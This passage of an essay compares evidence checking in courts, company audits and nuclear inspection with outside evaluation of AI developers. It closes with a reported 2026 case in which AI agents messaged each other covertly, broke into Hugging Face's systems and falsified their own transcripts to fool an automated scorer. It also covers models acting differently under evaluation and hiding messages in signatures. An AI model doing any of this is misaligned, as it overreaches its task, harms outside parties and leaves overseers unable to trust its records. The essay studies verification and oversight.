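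The courts' history supports much of this. The court in *Taylor* accepted the bank film because people explained how they had handled it, and a judge who admits a hash-matched copy still relies on whoever signed the certificate. But the technician in *Taylor* did not have to know what was on the film, so it could contradict witnesses the technician had no connection to. Recordings need only that much independence to serve as Rini's backstop. This history is also a weaker guide to the future because most people then could not make a good fake.

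If courts go back to relying on witnesses, Rini's and Habgood-Coote's views lead to different advice. If Rini is right, witnesses will be less reliable once recordings can no longer contradict them, so courts would need other ways to keep them honest, such as cross-examination and independent witnesses. The same would apply to an AI company's answers in an interview with METR, which are more trustworthy if the staff know that METR can check them against logs the company cannot rewrite. If Habgood-Coote is right, less would change, because recordings always depended on people to vouch for them. The task would be to decide who may handle a record, what they must disclose about it, and what happens to them if they lie.

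### Calling a genuine record fake

Deepfakes let dishonest people dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". Bayes' rule shows why the tactic can work. Suppose a viewer thinks a politician is 20% likely to have taken a bribe, which is odds of 1:4. A video of the handover has a 20% chance of surfacing if the politician took the bribe, and a 0.1% chance of being forged if not. The likelihood ratio is 200, so the video raises the viewer's confidence to 98%. If forgery becomes easier and that 0.1% rises to 2%, the ratio drops to 10, and the same genuine video raises the viewer's confidence only to 71%.

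The politician's denial should hardly matter. An innocent politician would certainly call the video fake, and a guilty one would do so perhaps 90% of the time, so the denial lowers the viewer's confidence that the video is real only from 71% to 69%. This is a good argument for the first step of draft Rule 901(c), under which a bare claim of fabrication is not enough to challenge the evidence.

The committee would also limit more general attacks on recordings. Its note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

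Excluding such demonstrations risks leaving jurors with the wrong idea of how common forgery is. In the bribery example, the frequency of forgery made far more difference than the denial, so a juror who wrongly thinks that fakes are rare will trust the video too much. But Grossman warned in remarks published by Thomson Reuters that jurors who hear too much about deepfakes may come to doubt all evidence, including legitimate evidence. Neither risk is easy to measure. The committee's position is probably sensible for a text message whose sender and recipient can both testify, but it is harder to defend for a video with no known source.

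Canadian judges have similar guidance. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes advice that judges should decide a "deepfake defence" on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it merely because the technology exists or dismiss it outright. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

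Requiring evidence of fabrication works best when both sides can examine the file and its history. If an AI developer dismissed a leaked transcript as fake, it would usually hold the only server logs that could show whether the transcript was real. A third-party evaluator would normally have to ask the developer for those logs, whereas a court can order a party to hand them over.

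## Company accounts: forged papers and staged inspections

Company auditors also have to ask the audited party for much of their evidence. A company that sells shares to the public publishes accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them and signs an opinion on whether they are fair. The company pays the firm and supplies most of the papers the firm examines. After a large fraud came to light in 1938, American accountants made it standard to inspect a company's goods and to write directly to the people who owed it money. Later frauds got past both checks.

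### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., certified its 1937 accounts, which showed assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of those assets did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million supposedly owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, published its findings in December 1940, and SEC (1968) reprints a summary.

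The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud under his own name. Two of his brothers worked for him under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping and warehousing. McKesson's records showed purchases of crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept the goods in their own warehouses. The records also showed a sales agent selling the drugs abroad and a Montreal banking firm handling the payments. All seven firms were inventions or fronts, and a third brother ran their offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts.

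The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members in a confidential letter that the auditors had done a good deal of checking. They compared stock sheets with stock records, and prices with invoices and trade journals. From 1935 they also received letters, posted straight to their offices, purporting to confirm how much stock the five suppliers held, but these were apparently forged too. More than 700 customer accounts had money owing, and the auditors discussed writing to the customers, but the president asked them not to. They decided it was unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent, with prompt payment and no bad debts. When the fraud came out, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed that this was "the best-run department in the business", according to TIME's *ACCOUNTING*.

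The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, but only about 3% of that time, roughly 600 hours, on the two units where the fraud took place. More hours might not have helped. The SEC thought that if the same staff had checked every transaction, they would merely have read more fictitious documents. The auditors were in the same position as the witness in the earlier invented example who read only the record.

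Price Waterhouse argued that no practical system could stop a president who conspired with key employees, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of looking for them. The SEC disagreed. It accepted that the audits had largely followed standard practice at the time but found that the auditors had not been vigilant or inquisitive enough. Until 1935 the drugs were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where the auditors could have checked for them or questioned the employees who had counted them.

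### The two new checks

In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants adopted new procedures, which appear in its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Auditors were expected to attend the stock-taking if stock was important to the accounts and attending was practicable and reasonable. If customers owed a significant amount, auditors were expected to ask them directly to confirm it.

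The institute limited what it promised. It said that auditors were not experts in materials and would continue to rely on the client's integrity unless something made them suspicious. For goods in an outside warehouse, a letter sent directly by the warehouse was enough unless the goods were a significant share of the company's assets, in which case auditors also had to make further inquiries.

The warehouse rule was surprisingly lenient, since Price Waterhouse had already been getting the kind of letter it required. The fictitious stock came to about 11% of McKesson's reported assets, so the rule would probably have required further inquiries, but it did not specify which ones. By contrast, the SEC thought that when a company did its business "completely offstage through agents unknown to the auditors", auditors had to use completely independent methods to find out whether those agents were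 reliable.

The SEC also recommended that auditors attend shareholders' meetings and state whether they had received all the information and access they needed. Auditors who quit partway through an audit would still have to report what they had done and why they had stopped, and the company would send that report to every shareholder. This requirement, like Anthropic's agreement to let METR say that its review was under way, would make a missing report harder to hide.

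### Salad oil

In the early 1960s Anthony De Angelis, who ran the Allied Crude Vegetable Oil company, borrowed heavily against soybean oil in storage tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. His lenders relied on receipts for the oil from a subsidiary of American Express, which ran a warehouse operation at the site and checked the tanks.

An inspector measures the depth of liquid in a tank by lowering a weighted tape through a hatch at the top. Oil floats on water, so a tank of water with a layer of oil on top gives the same depth reading as a full tank of oil, and a sample taken near the surface is real oil. If ten tanks each held 38 feet of water under 2 feet of oil, an inspector would record 400 feet of oil when there were only 20. Pipes also connected many of the tanks, so Allied's workers could pump the same oil from one to another between measurements.

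Allied went bankrupt in November 1963, after De Angelis made huge bets on the price of soybean oil. Lenders who tried to claim their oil found mostly water and lost well over $100 million. Reporters later noticed that Allied's supposed holdings were larger than the government's figure for all the soybean oil in the country, a comparison anyone could have made without visiting Bayonne.

Unlike Price Waterhouse, which had not gone to see the crude drugs, the inspectors went to the tanks, but De Angelis controlled the site. His staff ran the pumps and knew where the inspectors would take their measurements, and the warehouse company had hired some of its own workers from his payroll. Mary Toft's doctors had the same problem until they moved her to a place where they could watch her constantly. At Bayonne, the equivalent would have been to shut the valves, measure every tank on the same day and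 take samples from the bottom.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, Wirecard attributed half its revenue and all its profits to business in Asia, where partner firms supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. A trustee was supposed to be holding the earnings in bank accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion of this cash did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean audit opinions for almost a decade.

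For several years the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. EY did not check with the bank between 2016 and 2018, according to a Financial Times report cited in City A.M.'s *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit ‘risked misinterpretation’*. EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, Citadelle. OCBC later said that neither company had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

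EY nearly uncovered the Wirecard fraud in 2016, when it queried a reply from the trustee Citadelle about €150 million that Citadelle was supposed to be holding. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", that two departments always worked on such requests, and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day, in an email to Wirecard. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, has since told a Munich court that in later years he forged bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf.

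Martin Wambach, who investigated EY's work for the German parliament, concluded that in the 2018 audit EY had apparently checked the Asian revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. If the business was invented, these two sources were not independent, and they agreed for the same reason that McKesson's papers did.

Bellenhaus is both a defendant and the main prosecution witness, so he may have reasons to shape his story. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies the charges and says that the business was real and that others diverted the profits. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on 14 January 2027.

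In October 2019, after press allegations, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to investigate. KPMG insisted on choosing its own procedures and on the right to publish its report if Wirecard did not. Its lead investigator, Alexander Geschonneck, described the work to a parliamentary inquiry, as recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 8. Sitzung* (2020). Wirecard delivered some documents months late and kept postponing interviews. Neither Wirecard nor EY gave KPMG adequate proof of the trust balances when it asked. Geschonneck said his team had only applied the ordinary German standards, including the one on confirmations from third parties. KPMG had not proved fraud, but it refused to treat the lack of evidence as a formality. In April 2020 it reported that it had not seen sufficient evidence of the customers, the revenue or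 the cash.

By then Wirecard was saying that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. EY saw account statements that the banks later told it were spurious. Philippine investigators also found a false bank certificate dated 17 March 2020. According to Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam*, they reasoned that nobody could have issued it that day because a Covid lockdown had closed the banks. An official quoted in Inquirer's *Officials* said that at least two junior branch employees had issued bogus certifications to put off Wirecard's foreign auditors. According to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, the central bank's governor said initial reports indicated that no money had entered the country.

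Newspapers have also reported that people posed as bank staff for the auditors, both during visits to bank branches in Manila and on video calls. These reports are less well established than the forged papers. The Philippine officials described false certificates from real junior employees, which would have been enough to mislead a visitor without anyone posing as staff.

### Controlling the channel

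The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its current standard on confirmations, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The standard did not govern Wirecard's audits, but it deals with several of the weaknesses in them.

Under AS 2310, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly to the outside source and receives the answer directly. If the source replies to anyone else, the auditor has to ask it to send the reply again. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or lacks a signature may mean that someone has intercepted it. The auditor must not use another firm to carry the messages electronically if the company being audited could override that firm's safeguards. For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either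 get a confirmation this way or look directly at the third party's own records, for instance on a bank's secure website. According to the standard, a form that leaves the amount blank may give better evidence than one that asks the source to agree with a figure, because the source has to know the amount to fill it in.

Under these rules, EY should have given little weight to Citadelle's second email in 2016 until Citadelle sent it to EY, and a screenshot from Wirecard would not count as direct access to a bank's records. The auditor has to control the channel to the source. An AI evaluator can do something similar by testing a model through an ordinary customer account rather than a connection the developer set up for the evaluation. That would help show which model customers get, but would reveal nothing about more powerful models the company uses only internally.

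Sending evidence directly to auditors does little good if the sender is fake or dishonest. In the McKesson case, the auditors directly received letters in the names of suppliers that did not exist. Under AS 2310, auditors should choose sources who know the facts and consider whether those sources might have a motive to mislead, but that judgement is left to the auditor. An auditor could still accept a trustee, or a bank branch with a dishonest clerk, as a source.

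A hypothetical example shows how much it matters who answers an auditor's letter to a bank. Suppose a bank confirms a real balance 98% of the time, and an honest bank wrongly confirms a fictitious one 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.001 = 980, so a confirmation is nearly conclusive. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a person who invents a balance also controls whoever answers the letter. A fictitious balance then gets confirmed about 5.1% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 19. Better protection for the messages cannot raise it above 20. To raise it further, the auditor has to learn more about who is replying, perhaps by finding the bank's address independently and writing to its head office as well as the branch.

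### Arthur Andersen's reputation

All these checks assume that the auditor wants to find the truth. One reason to expect this is that an auditor's signature is worth paying for only if outsiders believe it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a large firm risks more from a bad audit, because it could lose income from all its other clients. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), finding it implausible that an accounting firm would join a client's fraud for the sake of the fees.

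Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, a Houston energy company that was using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of them. Enron's own chief financial officer ran some of the partnerships. Andersen should have been well placed to refuse. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, roughly half of one per cent of its annual revenue of about $9 billion, and the firm told recruits how its founder had once lost a railway's business rather than approve misleading accounts. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

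Andersen had a great deal to lose from a scandal, but all the partners would share that loss, while the partner in charge of the Enron account would lose most of his own work if Enron left. Headquarters did not correct for this difference in incentives. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. When Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's internal standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

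Reputation also depends on what outsiders find out and what they do about it. In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million penalty to settle SEC charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management, and most of its large clients stayed. Partners could reasonably have concluded that the firm could survive a bad audit. Even a firm that wants to protect its name can't report what it never saw. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important information about one of the partnerships.

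Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents in October 2001 as the SEC began to ask questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm was left.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage to Andersen came from its loss of reputation. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found in *Shredded Reputation* (2002) that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell when Andersen admitted to shredding documents, as if investors had begun to doubt those audits too. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree later attributed much of the fall to other market news at the time. The criminal charge might have ruined Andersen anyway, since clients could hardly keep an auditor that was about to lose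 its licence.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared how often the large clients of the biggest accounting firms had to correct their published accounts. Andersen's record was not significantly worse than its competitors', which makes it harder to explain Enron as the failure of one unusually careless auditor.

American Express behaved more as the reputation argument predicts, but only after the salad oil fraud was exposed. It disputed its legal responsibility for its subsidiary's receipts, yet paid creditors tens of millions of dollars, largely to protect its name. Lenders had accepted the receipts partly because of that name, but having a reputation to protect had not led anyone to take a sample from the bottom of the tanks.

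## Nuclear inspection: seals, cameras and people on a rival's territory

Unlike American Express, which trusted the customer whose oil it was checking, governments that negotiate nuclear treaties assume from the start that the other side may cheat. Yet most of the evidence is on the other side's territory. According to Allan Krass's 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States thought a promise to disarm meant little without adequate checks, while the Soviet Union thought that checking military activities before anyone had disarmed amounted to spying. Krass saw little reason to doubt that both were sincere.

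### A sensor that neither side trusts

Both worries came up in the late 1970s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A seismometer inside the Soviet Union would pick up underground explosions too small for distant instruments to detect. But the host, the country where the sensor stands, controls the ground around it and the line that carries its readings, so the monitor, the country that relies on those readings, fears that the host will swap the record of an explosion for a recording of a quiet day. The host, in turn, fears that a sealed foreign box will send home more than seismic readings. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

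Engineers put the seismometer down a borehole in a sealed container. If the container detects an attempt to open it, it erases the secret key inside, a long number that the sensor uses to protect its data. The host can still destroy the sensor, but the monitor will notice when the readings stop.

The readings also have to cross the host's territory. The sensor can send each reading in plain text with an authenticator, a short number that it calculates from the reading and a secret key. The host can then read every measurement, but if it changes a single digit, the authenticator no longer matches, and the host cannot calculate a new one without the key. This is better than encrypting the readings, which would also prevent forgery but would stop the host from reading them.

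Authenticating sensor data with a secret key that the monitor also holds protects the monitor but leaves the host exposed. The monitor could invent a reading of an explosion that never happened, and other countries could not tell which side was lying. Digital signatures help because the sensor signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures. But whoever built the sensor may have kept a copy of the private key. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, addressed this by combining two or more authentication channels, so that each country has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge a reading undetected unless every party takes part, and no part of the data is secret from anyone.

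Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a host could cheat only by manipulating the data. A host could also set off a small bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The record would then be authentic but show only a faint tremor.

Signing had also made it possible to hide messages in the signatures themselves. Simmons discovered this in 1978 in a different scheme, in which the United States was the host. The Americans were considering moving missiles among 1,000 silos, and Soviet sensors would have reported how many silos were full but not which ones. The sensors would have signed their messages so that the Americans could not forge them. But if a message has more than one valid signature, the choice between them can carry information. With two valid signatures per message, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so ten messages can carry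 ten hidden bits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The Americans would have seen only readable messages with correct signatures.

Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel. The United States never used the missile scheme. According to the blog post *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the scheme's cost rather than to the flaw he had found.

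A host can close this channel by requiring a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. But a rigged sensor could still hide a message in the last digits of its seismic readings, which are mostly noise. To guard against this, the host might run its own seismometer next to the foreign one and compare the readings, or ask for several identical sensors, install one at random and take the others apart.

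### Counting uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, relies on several instruments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them and must accept the agency's inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

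Each state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Baker argues that a declaration helps even if it is false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

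Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They count items, measure them with tape measures and tip cans to test their weight. Radiation detectors and laboratory samples can expose subtler tricks, such as dummy items or a little material missing from each of many cans. For each plant, the agency works out

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

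A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 549.8 kg, the difference may be measurement error, but a measurement of 520 kg needs an explanation.

Measuring everything again on each visit would be expensive, so inspectors close containers with seals and point cameras at them. One long-used seal is a small metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface. The agency photographs the scratches before use and compares them with the photograph when an inspector returns the seal, which makes the seal hard to counterfeit. If the seal is intact and the camera shows nobody touching the container, the earlier measurement still holds. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". Like the matching hashes that courts accept, it shows only that nothing has changed since a certain moment, and it can't show that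 the container held nuclear material to begin with.

The inspected state has some control over all this. In US–Soviet missile inspections, according to Baker, the hosts typically escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment. This is worryingly similar to what De Angelis's staff could do at Bayonne. Inspectors therefore tested equipment against known standards. Arms-control inspectors also arrive at short notice and choose at random what to examine. The superpowers monitored each other most closely at three missile assembly sites, where 30 monitors from the other side lived and worked nearby. They watched the perimeter and checked large objects leaving through the gates, but did not go inside.

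### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Suppose a state declares 200 cans of uranium and has secretly emptied ten of them. Inspectors who open 20 cans at random have a 66% chance of finding at least one empty can, and opening 50 raises the chance to 95%. If the state instead keeps uranium in a building it never declared, opening all 200 cans will not reveal it.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad to check the fuel for Iraq's declared reactors, and they reported nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iraq had come close to a bomb without having to break a seal on its declared fuel. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself,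 in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

Even with their new powers, inspectors could not count on Iraq's cooperation. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give back documents it had found about the weapons programme.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of physical samples suggested that the country had done so several times. The agency then asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused.

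The agency responded to these failures with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can go to nearly any location, often with a day's notice or less, and can wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material. Baker adds that they get wide authority to interview people who work in the nuclear programme. The older agreements also allowed special inspections, but demanding one was politically much harder.

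Inspectors still have to know where to look. They depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share, and Baker warns that documents from such sources might be fake. Inspectors can collect evidence that comes from neither the accuser nor the accused by wiping a cloth over a surface at the suspected site.

Baker found no known major failure of inspections under the protocol. That is encouraging, but there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a violation that nobody has discovered would not be counted among the known failures.

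### Iran closes the doors

Iran had been applying the protocol provisionally under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, but it stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. For a while the agency's cameras kept running in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if a new agreement lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board had censured it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

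Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Some inspections resumed after an agreement in Cairo that September. In November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had been to many of the undamaged facilities. The next day, after the board had passed another resolution against Iran, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which uses low-enriched fuel from Russia.

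The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60% and would need little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that weapons need. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. If all 440.9 kg was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which fits Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for ten.

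The agency has since lost continuity of knowledge over this material, which it should check every month under its guidelines. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) still reports that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. In its more careful June report, the agency states that it cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. It also cannot tell whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges Iran has, and without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that there are no secret sites.

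Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

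Satellite pictures fill some of the gap. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. The agency could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying.

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could weigh and seal whatever uranium they found and start a new chain of custody. But if they found only 350 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or someone had moved it. They also could not observe the work done in the centrifuge workshops over the past five years.

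Iran says it is refusing because it remains under threat. According to Associated Press, it told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president kept threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work had to stay confidential. Iran faces the host's side of Simmons's problem in a more dangerous setting, since an exact list of where the uranium is would also help someone plan an air strike. In February the agency had offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, which would have kept inspectors away from a bombed site but would not have removed this worry.

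Iran's treaty obligations have not been enough to get inspectors in. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, before the strikes, because it had not cooperated over suspected nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board then repeatedly put off reporting the breach to the UN Security Council, hoping that Iran would change course (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It reported the breach on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain,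 France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites.

Like KPMG at Wirecard, the agency is reporting that it has not seen the evidence it needs. It has not concluded that Iran is building a bomb with the unverified uranium. Outsiders cannot check all of its reasoning because, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains, international inspection bodies publish some of their data, share some only with member states and guard the rest closely.

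### What carries over to AI

Baker studied this history to find out whether countries could verify a treaty on AI, and was cautiously optimistic. The paper considers rules for training AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance partly through mechanisms built into the chips. The paper concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame.

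Secrecy is one of these difficulties, because states might have to reveal where their data centres are. The superpowers accepted a similar disclosure when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Cost is another difficulty, but Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections, provided that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get round the rules. Baker recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and starting a limited inspection system early, even if it has gaps. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the shock of Iraq pushed governments to strengthen theirs.

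The comparison works best for chips because they, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. It works less well for trained models because someone can copy a model without moving the original, so a seal on one computer cannot show whether copies exist elsewhere. Unlike uranium, chips give off no telltale radiation, and wiping surfaces in an empty warehouse would not show that chips had been there. Baker expects governments to be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until the risks seem more pressing.

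Even with full access, inspectors would need to know what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms-control inspectors use physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts in the field would generally accept. And unlike uranium, which weighs the same whether or not an inspector is there, an AI model may recognize that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

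An AI evaluator is also in a weaker position than the IAEA when it is refused access, because developers often have no binding agreement to let outside evaluators in. Iran's refusal breaches such an agreement, and the IAEA can document the breach and report it to the Security Council.

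## The Hugging Face incident: investigators given falsified and incomplete records

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own by running commands on a computer, attacked another company. OpenAI had signed nothing like a safeguards agreement, but it invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. The researchers received far more material than most outside evaluators do, but some of it was false, and they lacked more than half of what they needed until the last of their three visits.

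On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents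 were responsible.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that they took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

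The investigators were on the premises, but they arrived more than two weeks after the attack, so they mostly read records. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's commands, the computer's output and the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

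### Why the agents falsified their transcripts

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held the flags back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They looked for ways to pass off a cheat as an honest success, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any transcript check, so as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted the flags straight away and passed.

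At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command or reply differs from the real one. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print the word REAL, but the recorded reply is SPOOFTEST. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests like this one, and obvious once somebody looked at them. But at least 20% of the agents clearly considered tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave figures of around 50%.

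Whenever the agents wrote down a reason for tampering, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. That is mildly reassuring about their aims, but the false entries still ended up in the files the investigators had to read. OpenAI's records were partly false even though no one on its staff had lied, unlike at McKesson and Wirecard, where people forged papers to deceive the auditors.

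OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The attestation came from the audited party, and even if it was completely true, it could cover only what OpenAI's staff had done to the files, not what the agents had done while the files were being written.

The investigators learned of the falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. The search that found the 96 also missed a falsification by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

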